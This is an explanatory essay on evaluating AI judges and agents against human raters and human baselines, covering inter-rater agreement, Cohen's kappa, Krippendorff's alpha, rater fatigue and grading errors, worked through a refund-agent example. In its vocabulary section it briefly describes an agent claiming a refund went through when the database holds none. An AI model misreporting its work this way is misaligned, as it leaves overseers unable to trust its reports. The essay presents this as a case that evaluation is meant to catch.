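# Human performance as the standard for judging AI judges and agents

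## Two uses of people as a standard

Developers test AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring the results. A program can do the scoring when the right answer is a number, or code that either runs or does not. Summaries, advice and conversations with customers need a reader, and that reader is now often another language model because there are usually far more outputs than people have time to read. Researchers check such a model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same outputs. They also have people do the same tasks as the AI system and compare the results. People make mistakes and disagree with one another in both roles, so anyone who uses them as a standard also has to measure how often they do so.

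Suppose a company uses one language model to answer refund requests and a second to mark each answer pass or fail. A manager will trust the second model once it is 90% accurate. To check this, the team asks two experienced members of the support staff to mark the same hundred answers separately, and they agree on 78. If the model's marks match the first expert's exactly, its accuracy is 100% measured against the first expert and 78% measured against the second. The team can't tell whether the model meets the manager's threshold until somebody decides whose marks count as correct, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either expert.

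The figures are invented, but Eugene Yan reports getting requirements for 90% accuracy or more in *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (November 2025), a guide for teams building AI products. He answers that human annotators rarely reach that level themselves.

### The vocabulary, with a refund agent as the example

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sketches a test in which a customer-support agent has to handle a refund for a frustrated customer. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search of the order database, reading the result and picking its next step, until it stops.

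That assignment, with its inputs and its criterion of success, is a *task*. One attempt at it is a *trial*. Evaluators run several trials per task because a model may behave differently each time. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial: the messages, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and any reasoning the model wrote. Other writers call it a log, a trace or a trajectory. Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. The two can differ, for example when an agent writes that a refund has gone through but the database holds no refund.

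A *grader* is anything that scores a trial or an output. Anthropic's sketch combines several. One piece of code checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks for three tool calls, which verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation. A third checks that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A language model reads the conversation and uses a rubric, a written set of criteria, to decide whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the company's actual policy. A language model used this way is a *judge*, also called an "LLM-as-a-judge", "LLM-evaluator" or "autograder". In older papers, "judge" means a person. A person who scores outputs is a *rater*, called an "annotator" or "coder" in many papers.

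To check a judge, an evaluator needs a verdict to compare with the judge's, called the *reference label*. Studies obtain it in different ways. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used one expert's labels for 320 responses as the reference. A second expert labelled 100 of the 320 without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's, to test whether two people could apply the labelling scheme consistently. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, had at least two annotators label each of 300 answers and used the majority label. A third annotator stepped in when the others could not agree. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) combined the labels of five experts into one.

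The choice affects what a judge's accuracy means. If the standard is a single expert, some of the judge's apparent errors may be the expert's mistakes. A majority vote removes some of those mistakes but hides disagreement, since an item that split the raters two to one gets the same label as it would have if all three had agreed. *Human consistency*, which is how often independent raters give the same verdict on the same items, is therefore worth reporting separately, and some statistics for measuring it correct for chance agreement.

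A *human baseline* is people's measured performance on the same tasks an AI system gets. For the refund agent, support staff would handle the same customers under the same policy, and the same graders would score their work.

Grading errors need names too. A trial is a *genuine failure* if, for example, the agent refunds the wrong order and the graders fail it. It is a *wrong fail* if the agent makes the right refund and the customer gets a confirmation, but the graders fail the agent because it sent the confirmation through a different tool from the one the code checks. It is a *wrong pass* if the agent refunds a purchase that the policy excludes and the judge overlooks it. A task is a *broken task* if no agent can both do the job and pass, as when the customer is owed 140 but the code accepts nothing above 100.

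### People as raters, people as workers

Evaluators measure an AI judge against human raters by having both score the same outputs and counting how often their verdicts match. They measure an agent against human workers by having both attempt the same tasks and comparing their scores.

The phrase "human-level" covers both uses, which is a good reason to distrust it. If a judge agrees with the support staff as often as the staff agree with one another, that is some evidence that it can mark refund conversations, but not that the agent handles refunds as well as the staff do. The two uses may also require different people, because those who are best with angry customers may not be the most careful markers.

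Disagreement between people also means something different in each comparison. When two raters give different verdicts on one output, one of them has made a mistake, the criterion is unclear, or the case has more than one reasonable reading, and any of these weakens the standard for the judge. When two workers get different scores on one task, the evaluator learns how hard the task is and how widely skill varies, which makes the baseline more informative. An agent can also outperform everyone in the baseline, whereas a judge cannot score better than a perfect match with its reference labels, even where the labels are mistaken.

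*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, makes both comparisons. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, that serves as the human baseline. Other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabeled versions from the human and a model. The main measure is how often these raters preferred the model's version or called it a tie. A single comparison took a rater over an hour on average, so the team also trained an automated grader to imitate the raters. They assessed it by comparing its agreement with the raters to the raters' agreement with each other.

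The human-written deliverables don't show whether the automated grader works, and the raters' agreement with each other doesn't show how good the models' deliverables were. The comparison between human and model work still depends on the raters, because the win rate is calculated from their verdicts. Any such comparison needs someone or something to score the human baseline, and a grader's quirks may affect its scores for people and agents differently. Patwardhan and colleagues note that raters may have recognised some models by their style even with the models' names removed, which could have affected their verdicts.

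### Where the two working rules come from

Practitioners have a short rule for each comparison. Yan's rule for judges is "The benchmark is human performance, not perfection". Yan argues that human raters are inconsistent and miss many defects once they tire after hundreds of samples. A judge that catches more defects than the raters do, and does so more consistently, therefore succeeds even if it falls short of the manager's 90%. Yan sees scale as the main benefit, since a judge can apply one criterion to hundreds of outputs in minutes.

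Yan's earlier article, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, set a somewhat different target, under which the judge should correlate with people as well as people correlate with each other. Checking this takes only the raters' own scores. The later version requires showing that a judge catches defects that raters miss, so someone must first find those defects, through a slower second look or a better expert. It therefore lets a team demand less of its judge, but the team still has just as much work to do on its reference labels. Both versions are in use. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, for instance, follows the earlier one and defends its judges on the grounds that they agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another.

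This idea is much older than language models. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were building programs to decide which meaning of a word is intended, for example whether "sentence" refers to grammar or to a court. In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) tried to work out what would count as a good score. Their lower bound was the score of a crude program that ignores context and always picks the most common meaning. For the upper bound, they assumed that the ability to *measure* performance depends largely on getting reliable judgments from people. This bound limits what an evaluator can demonstrate, so a program might be better than anyone can show. They also noticed that the upper bound changed a great deal depending on the instructions they gave people. In the refund company,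 a clearer marking guide might raise the number of agreements from 78 to 90 without either expert learning anything new about refunds.

Anthropic's rule for evaluating agents is that failures "should seem fair", meaning that a person who looks at a failed trial can see what the agent got wrong and why. The rule appears in a passage on reading transcripts. It matters when an agent's score stops rising, because the score alone doesn't show developers whether the agent has reached its limit or the evaluation is rejecting good work.

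The same guide's test for a good task uses people in both roles. Two experts in the field, acting as raters, should independently reach the same verdict on whether a trial passed. They should also be able to pass the task themselves, as workers. A task that fails either requirement needs rewriting.

Both rules come from product engineering, and they are less independent than they look because Yan now works at Anthropic. However, public bodies give much the same advice. *Best Practice* (2026) is joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and reading transcripts, especially those of failed runs. It also recommends a statistically robust human baseline where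 the aim is to compare AI with the alternatives. Agent evaluations are outside its formal scope, but it says many of its practices apply to them.

### What connects the rules

Both rules are about graders. If a refund agent passed 60% of its trials, that figure is the share the graders accepted, and readers have to infer from it what the agent can do. The inference fails if there are many wrong fails or many wrong passes, and it can fail even when the two cancel out and the total looks sensible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a bare pass or fail discards the actions and reasoning that would expose such errors. They say grading itself can introduce errors when judges vary from run to run, matching rules are too brittle, or correct answers change over time. They want evaluators to log the grader's input,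 rubric and decision together with the agent's work. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, likewise list checking whether an evaluation worked as intended as one purpose of reading logs.

Human raters check the grades an AI judge gives. When code does the grading, someone reads the transcripts of failed trials and decides whether the code was wrong to reject them. Evaluators can hand some of this reading to another language model that scans transcripts for signs of trouble, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants the model's findings validated against human labels too. Evaluators can also compare one judge with others, as *AMA-Bench* did with four alternative models, though judges with similar training may make the same mistakes. The checking usually ends with a person, whose judgment only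 another person can check, and the two may disagree.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) draws on measurement theory from the social sciences to question four assumptions behind the use of AI judges, including that a judge can act as a proxy for human judgment. Part of the problem is that human raters can apply the wrong standard. If they reward politeness when the team wanted correct refunds, a judge that agrees with them perfectly will reward politeness too, and measuring that agreement won't reveal the error. Checking judges against people is still the best method available for most open-ended work, but its value depends on how carefully the team chooses the raters, instructs them and measures how far they agree with each other.

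For someone who has to run such an evaluation, or decide whether to believe one, that leaves seven questions:

1. How consistent are the raters with one another, once chance agreement is set aside?
2. Given that consistency, how accurate can anyone show the judge to be?
3. How should a team build the judge, and on which outputs should it compare the judge with raters?
4. Is the judge close enough to a human rater to take that rater's place?
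5. How well do people do the agent's tasks, and did they work under comparable conditions?
6. When a trial failed, was the agent at fault or the evaluation?
7. How many of the benchmark's tasks are unfair, and how far do they distort its scores?

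## Measuring how consistent people are

An agreement rate means little unless the team also knows how often each rater used each label. Two support experts might agree on 78 out of 100 refund answers. If each expert fails half of the answers, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so 78 is much better than chance. If each fails only 12, with one failure in common, they also agree on 78, but they would agree on about 79 by chance.

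### Collecting the labels

The team picks a set of outputs like those the judge will later score, including enough bad ones for raters to disagree about. At least two raters label the whole set from the same written instructions, without seeing each other's labels. The team computes agreement, reads the items on which the raters differed, rewrites any instructions that caused the disagreement, and repeats the process on new outputs. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes this loop as the usual pilot phase of a labelling project. Raters who join later first label a small set with known answers. Once agreement is good enough, the raters can divide the remaining outputs among themselves, which saves time and money, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out.

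Agreement between raters has to be measured before they discuss the items, because afterwards it measures how persuasive one of them was. *Thomson* (2026) sets out a workflow for clinicians, lawyers and other expensive raters in which the experts label items independently before any discussion, then reconcile only selected items after the full round. For the same reason, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports how often its raters agreed before they settled their disputes.

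Agreement should also be reported separately for each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the reference labels of 50 items with a second round of labelling. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87 for naturalness and 0.51 for response length. An average over the criteria would have hidden the criteria with weak agreement. The original labels date from when the items were written, so this is not quite a comparison of two raters.

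### Pass/fail, scales and pairwise choices

Researchers have not settled on one kind of label. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in full. Yes-or-no labels appeared in 26% of them, and pairwise comparisons, Likert scales and numeric scores each appeared in 21% or 22%.

Yan recommends pass/fail for objective criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and a choice of win, lose or tie for matters of degree, such as which of two summaries is more concise. Yan objects to 1 to 5 scales because people can't reliably tell a 3 from a 4, even with a detailed rubric. Managers sometimes ask for the finer scores so that they can move the pass mark later, but in Yan's experience they never move it.

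In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two people judged a model's corrections on a five-level rubric and agreed on 68% of them. The paper reports their kappa as 0.54 in one passage and 0.45 in another. When the five levels were merged into two, kappa was 0.68. Merging levels cannot lower percent agreement, but it usually raises chance agreement too, so kappa does not always rise. The paper attributes the disagreement to the rubric, because two careful readers could not reliably distinguish a partial correction from an unchanged or worse answer.

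By contrast, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people rated language more consistently on fine scales than on coarse or binary ones. In the paper's own experiment, twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items rather than the raters, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. These figures are for the average of all twelve students' scores. The equivalent figures for a single student are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, which is closer to what a team with two raters will get. Li and colleagues did not test pass/fail, so the experiment can't settle the dispute with Yan. A scale seems better when a team averages many raters to detect small changes, and pass/fail when somebody has to act on each verdict.

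In a pairwise choice, a strict rater and a lenient one can pick the same winner, but that winner may still be unacceptable. Yan wants raters to have the option of a tie, because forcing a choice between two nearly identical outputs adds noise. However, raters can also disagree about whether two outputs are close enough to tie. In *IDEA* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 84.2% of 150 comparisons and on 91.4% of those with a clear winner, and most of the disagreement was over cases close to "Equal".

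Asking raters to mark specific errors gives developers the most usable information, but it may also be the format in which raters find it hardest to agree. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries, and the overlap between their markings never exceeded 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of items that two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs.

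Suppose two raters mark another 100 refund answers. Each fails 10, including 5 that they both fail. They both pass 85 and disagree on the other 10, so their agreement is 90%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares this with the agreement the raters would reach if each kept their own rate of passes and fails but handed the labels out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

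Chance agreement is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed across labels. If both raters pass 90% of items and fail 10%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

If a judge that passes every answer replaces one of the raters, it agrees with the remaining rater on 90 answers out of 100, as the colleague did. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90, so kappa is 0. The judge meets the manager's requirement of 90% accuracy, but it will never find a bad answer.

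*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, regardless of who gave them or which items they were for. For pass/fail labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a 1 to 5 scale, it is usually the squared difference, so the distance between 4 and 5 is 1 and the distance between 1 and 5 is 16. In the refund example, the observed disagreement is 0.10. There are 200 labels, 20 of them fails, so the expected disagreement is the probability that two randomly chosen labels differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199), or about 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or about 0.45.

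For two raters and a pass/fail label, alpha provides almost no information beyond kappa. It is more useful when a project has several raters, missing ratings, or labels that are not simple categories. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), for example, raters could attach several labels to one text, and the distance between two sets of labels depended on how much they overlapped.

Kappa has a well-known oddity. If each rater had failed 50 answers instead of 10, and they had still disagreed on 10, kappa would be 0.80 instead of 0.44. Some researchers consider this an unfair penalty on data in which one label is rare, and use other corrections for chance. Randolph's free-marginal kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. Gwet's AC1 assumes less chance agreement as one label becomes more common. Applied to the refund example, the measures come out like this:

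| Measure | Two raters | One rater and a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Randolph's kappa doesn't distinguish the human colleague from the useless judge, and AC1 gives the judge a slightly higher score. Cohen's kappa or alpha is safer when the failures matter most. The raw counts are worth printing too, because a support manager will understand them sooner than any coefficient. Here, each rater failed only half of the answers that the other one failed.

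### Why "substantial" means little

Yan calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 "substantial". On the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and "substantial" starts at 0.61. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) follows a third scale, on which 0.40 up to 0.75 is "intermediate to good". Mei and colleagues call kappas of 0.46 and 0.52 among their own coders "fair", but a few pages later they call 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate".

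Landis and Koch themselves described these boundaries as arbitrary, and nobody derived them from the consequences of a wrong grade. The verbal labels also don't account for sample size or for how common failures were, which alone moved kappa from 0.44 to 0.80 in the refund example. With 100 answers, only 15 of which any grader failed, the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale.

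### Finding the cause of a disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters. Kappa can be equally low whether the answers are ambiguous, the rubric is vague or one rater is stricter, but these problems need very different remedies.

A quick first check is to compare how often each rater uses each label. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters judged whether stigma was present and agreed on 62% of items. In the next round, one of the three raters was a newcomer, and agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from the newcomer's much lower threshold for seeing stigma, though these rates don't show whose threshold was right.

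If the rubric is vague, disagreements tend to cluster at one boundary, and a clearer rule should reduce them. Many of the disputes over factual accuracy in *Autorubric* were about whether an omission counts as a factual gap, which one sentence in the rubric might settle. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends sharpening definitions and adding borderline examples, then relabelling and recomputing agreement.

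The gain from a new rubric is easy to overstate. *DETECT* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.75 with a refined rubric, against 0.32 in earlier work with the original criteria, but warns that the two are not directly comparable because the datasets differ in size. Raters may also agree more because they are judging the same items a second time. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), alpha rose from 0.685 to 0.731 on one task and from 0.819 to 0.892 on another when raters made a second pass. A fair test of a new rubric therefore uses new items, and ideally keeps a few raters on the old rubric for comparison.

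Even with clear guidelines, people label some borderline cases differently. Abdulmumin and colleagues had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The guidelines said that a factual report of a bad event is neutral and that explicit criticism is negative, and gave six worked examples for each category. The students still split between negative and neutral 1,448 times, while the next most common pair of conflicting labels occurred 420 times. People often criticise indirectly or ironically in Setswana political talk, so many of those tweets may have had no single right label.

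A team can check a rater's consistency by slipping some items back in and seeing whether the rater labels them the same way twice. Differences of opinion between people can't explain any changes, because the same person gave both labels. The timing of the repeats helps narrow down the cause. A change between morning and late afternoon suggests fatigue, while a change over months may mean the rater has learned something. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, then repeat the task months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently in every myth. This was only one reader, but it suggests that people can be consistent in one part of a task and not in another.

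### How much fatigue matters

Yan's argument that an AI judge only needs to beat people rests largely on two claims, that kappas between human raters are often as low as 0.2 to 0.3 and that fatigue makes people miss up to half of the defects. Both figures come from one practitioner's experience and are given without data.

Controlled evidence confirms that fatigue affects human raters. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters on four work schedules as they scored about 14,000 spoken answers from the TOEFL, an English-language test. Of these answers, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the study could measure accuracy as well as consistency. Raters on shorter shifts or sessions did better on both, and the best schedule was a six-hour day split into three two-hour sessions. Accuracy was high overall, however.

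In the Setswana project, kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh, though the pooled figure of 0.76 still counted as "excellent". Two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop paying attention. They also worked faster over time, but speed did not predict disagreement. The best predictor was the time between the first and last students' labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that end-of-term deadlines caused the students to label later tweets at more widely spaced times. That is plausible, but data from only three people can't separate the effects of fatigue and deadlines. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been together and discussed their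 answers.

Another possible explanation for missed defects is that defects are rare. In experiments where people search images for a target, miss rates can rise from 10% to 30 or 40% just because targets become rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "absent", but no worse at telling a target from anything else. Small studies showed the largest effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Mind wandering also seems to contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a shape that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and occasionally asked them whether their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering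 accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare.

Finding a T among Ls is quite different from reading refund answers. Caruso and colleagues also discuss sorting tasks, in which people who get no feedback may do the opposite, broadening a category as it becomes rare. Raters who seldom see a bad answer might therefore start to fail acceptable ones.

A closer parallel is medical research, where reviewers read thousands of abstracts to find the few studies that belong in a review. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined 25 reviews that included only 5.48% of the candidate studies in the end. Individual reviewers' decisions on abstracts conflicted with the final list 10.76% of the time. This figure counts both studies wrongly kept and studies wrongly dropped, and badly written abstracts caused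 some of the conflicts. For misses alone, *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomized trial in which single reviewers missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. Earlier work cited in *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* found that single screening missed a median of 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%.

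Reviewers can therefore miss half of the defects, but that looks like a bad case, and adding a second reader is an easy way to guard against it. Yan's kappas are also at the low end of what others find. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) estimated how well single raters agree with the pooled verdict of all raters, which should be easier than agreeing with another individual. The kappas it reported ranged from 0.27, on a safety dataset, to 1.0. A team that assumes its own raters have a kappa of 0.25 because Yan's did could end up accepting a very poor judge.

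### When the raters really do differ

Raters who still disagree when they are rested and the rubric is clear may have a difference of opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024) used a second round to separate such differences from mistakes. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, and gave a reason for each label. They then reviewed their own and each other's labels and reasons. Raters found errors of their own in 37.6% of the pairs. The pairs came from a collection of disputed cases, so ordinary data should contain fewer errors. The labels to treat as real differences of opinion are those that a rater still defends on a second look, with a reason that colleagues accept.

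Differences of this kind tend to be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looked at the same four people, whose pairwise kappas ran from 0.31 to 0.41, and found persistent habits. One person chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another gave most of the "contradiction" labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate label variation into item difficulty, rater leanings and the interaction between them. In its case study, the raters' stable leanings mattered a great deal, and item difficulty alone did not explain the disagreement.

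Having experts and non-experts label the same items helps show why labelers disagree. If the experts agree with one another but the non-experts don't, the task probably takes knowledge that the non-experts lack. If each group agrees internally but not with the other, they are applying different standards, and the team has to decide which group's standard it wants. If neither group agrees internally, the problem is more likely the rubric or the items. Bavaresco and colleagues found that language models' scores tracked those of non-experts more closely than those of experts. They speculate that experts apply stricter criteria while non-experts rely on surface features.

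There may be no expert to ask about ordinary chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced many disagreements between raters to an answer's length, its layout, the way it refused a request, or the raters' personal taste. A refund company can settle a dispute over length by deciding that it wants short answers, but that is a decision about the product and doesn't mean the raters who preferred long answers were wrong.

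### What published studies leave out

Mei and colleagues checked their 284 papers for 20 details that a reader would need to repeat or interpret the human ratings. The median paper had only 7, even though any mention of a detail counted. Nearly all the papers named the qualities that people rated, 85% gave the number of items, and 77% gave the number of raters. Only about half included the raters' instructions. This is a serious gap, since *Thomson* cites an analysis in which 77% of such guidelines had at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale.

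Where papers gave the number of raters, the median was three. Among papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how much the raters agreed. About 30% explained how they resolved disagreements, most often by majority vote. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none had calculated in advance how many items they needed. About 22% described a way of ensuring quality, but such checks can miss errors. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 labels that had passed human quality control and found that 26% were wrong.

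Papers that used human ratings to validate an AI judge were not noticeably better documented than other papers. Mei and colleagues add that leaving out an agreement figure is not always a fault, because the figure means less when raters reach each verdict by discussion.

They argue that one paragraph can hold most of what a reader needs, and offer their own as a minimum template. For the refund company, with some invented details, it might read:

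> Two support staff, each with at least three years' experience of refunds, independently marked 100 answers that we picked at random from October's conversations. They used the attached rubric, which we had revised after a pilot on 40 other answers. Each marked 10 answers as failing, and 5 of those were the same (agreement 90%, kappa 0.44, 95% interval 0.16 to 0.73). They then discussed the 10 disputed answers, and a team leader decided the 3 they could not settle. Seven of the 10 disputes were about partial refunds, which the rubric did not mention.

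## What agreement with people says about a judge's accuracy

If an answer deserves either a pass or a fail, exactly one of the two refund experts is right when they disagree about it. Under a few assumptions, their rate of agreement therefore gives a rough estimate of how often each is right and how high a judge is likely to score against them.

### If raters make independent mistakes

Suppose each rater gives the right verdict with probability p. Mistakes are symmetric, so a rater is as likely to pass a bad answer as to fail a good one. They are also independent, so one rater's mistake on an answer doesn't make another rater's mistake more likely. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

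agreement between two raters = p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that is right with probability q agrees with a rater in the same two cases:

agreement between judge and rater = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If each rater is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), two raters agree 82% of the time. A perfect judge agrees with a rater 90% of the time, because the rater is wrong about the other 10%. A judge with q = 0.95 agrees with a rater 86% of the time, and one with q = 0.9 agrees 82% of the time, as another rater would. The judge's rate of agreement with a rater minus the rate at which two raters agree is (q − p)(2p − 1). So if raters do better than a coin toss, a judge agrees with them more often than they agree with each other only if it is more accurate than they are.

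The first formula can also be used to calculate experts' accuracy from how often they agree. If two experts agree on 78% of answers, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with either of them on about 87% of answers. It could meet a requirement of 90% agreement with one expert only by luck.

If half of the answers deserve to fail and each rater is right with probability p, the kappa between two raters is (2p − 1)². A perfect judge's kappa with one rater is the square root of that, 2p − 1. Yan's raters, with kappas of 0.2 to 0.3, would be right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect judge can't be expected to score 90% against it. A majority vote of five is right just under 90% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 93% of the time.

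| Accuracy of each rater | Agreement between raters | Kappa between raters | Perfect judge's agreement with one rater | Perfect judge's kappa with one rater | Perfect judge's agreement with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 75% | 0.50 | 84% |
| 87% | 78% | 0.56 | 87% | 0.75 | 96% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.64 | 90% | 0.80 | 97% |

The kappas depend on how many answers are bad, but the percentages don't. If 10 answers in 100 are bad and raters are right about 90% of both kinds, each rater marks 9 of the bad answers and 9 of the good ones as bad. Kappa between raters drops from 0.64 to 0.39. A perfect judge's kappa with one rater drops from 0.80 to 0.59, slightly less than 0.62, the square root of 0.39.

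### Human agreement is not a ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement between raters as the highest score a machine can reach. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared a classifier with human annotators on 13 languages, made this its main hypothesis. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in prominent journals, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors. This mistake can waste money and effort. SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings from 2015, was created partly because models had reached the supposed ceiling on older sets.

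Richie and colleagues tested the claim in simulations. Two simulated raters labelled items with some randomness, and a statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, the raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with a rater averaged about 0.35. When some items are harder than others, as they were here, a judge's expected kappa with a rater is at most the square root of the raters' kappa with each other, which in this case is 0.40.

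When the simulated raters applied different standards, the model beat human agreement by a wider margin because it learned a compromise between them. When it lacked information that the raters used, it did worse and could fall below human agreement. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which 20 real systems, across six papers, had beaten human agreement. They suspect that people kept believing human agreement was a ceiling on model scores partly because most older systems were too crude to reach it. Human agreement also predicts a model's score fairly well, which is easy to mistake for a limit on the score.

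In the simple model, the real limit on a judge's score is the accuracy of the reference labels. A perfect judge scores p against one rater whose accuracy is p, and more against a majority of raters. The upper bound that Gale, Church and Yarowsky described in 1992 was a similar limit.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to use agreement to set limits on accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. With a large panel, the raters' average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, so raters who agree 78% of the time are at most 88% accurate on average. This holds as long as one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The judge's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the panel's pooled label, provided that when the pooled label is wrong, the judge is at least as likely to be right as to make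 the same mistake. If the judge's minimum accuracy is above the raters' maximum average, the judge is more accurate than the average rater.

On this basis, Xu and colleagues concluded that several models were probably better than the average annotator at classifying sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The method needs a lot of data, though. If raters agree 78% of the time and the team wants 95% confidence in each limit, a judge would have to match the pooled label on about 94% of 1,000 answers to support the same conclusion. With only 100 answers, even a perfect match wouldn't be enough.

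### Mistakes that raters share

Suppose the refund policy changed last month, and the experts on the support team all still apply the old rule, which gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers. On the other 90%, each expert is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two experts then agree on about 91% of all answers. A perfect judge agrees with each expert on only about 86%, so it looks worse than a human colleague. A judge that applies the old rule and makes no other mistakes agrees with each expert on about 96%, so it looks better than a human colleague even though it is wrong on 10% of answers.

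The simple formula would give the experts' accuracy as about 96%, but it is 86%. The guarantee from Xu and colleagues also fails for the judge with the old rule, because whenever that rule causes the experts to make a mistake, the judge makes the same one.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents tested on simulated customers. If the simulation misrepresents how some groups of customers talk, raters can agree perfectly about the conversations and still misjudge the agent's ability.

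A system can also learn the habits of particular raters. Experts who classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal typically agree on 82 to 88% of them. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models that exceeded this range on a dataset labelled by a single team, and explains that a model can learn to copy one team's judgment. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns that a classifier which outperforms a realistic model of a human may simply be learning noise in the dataset.

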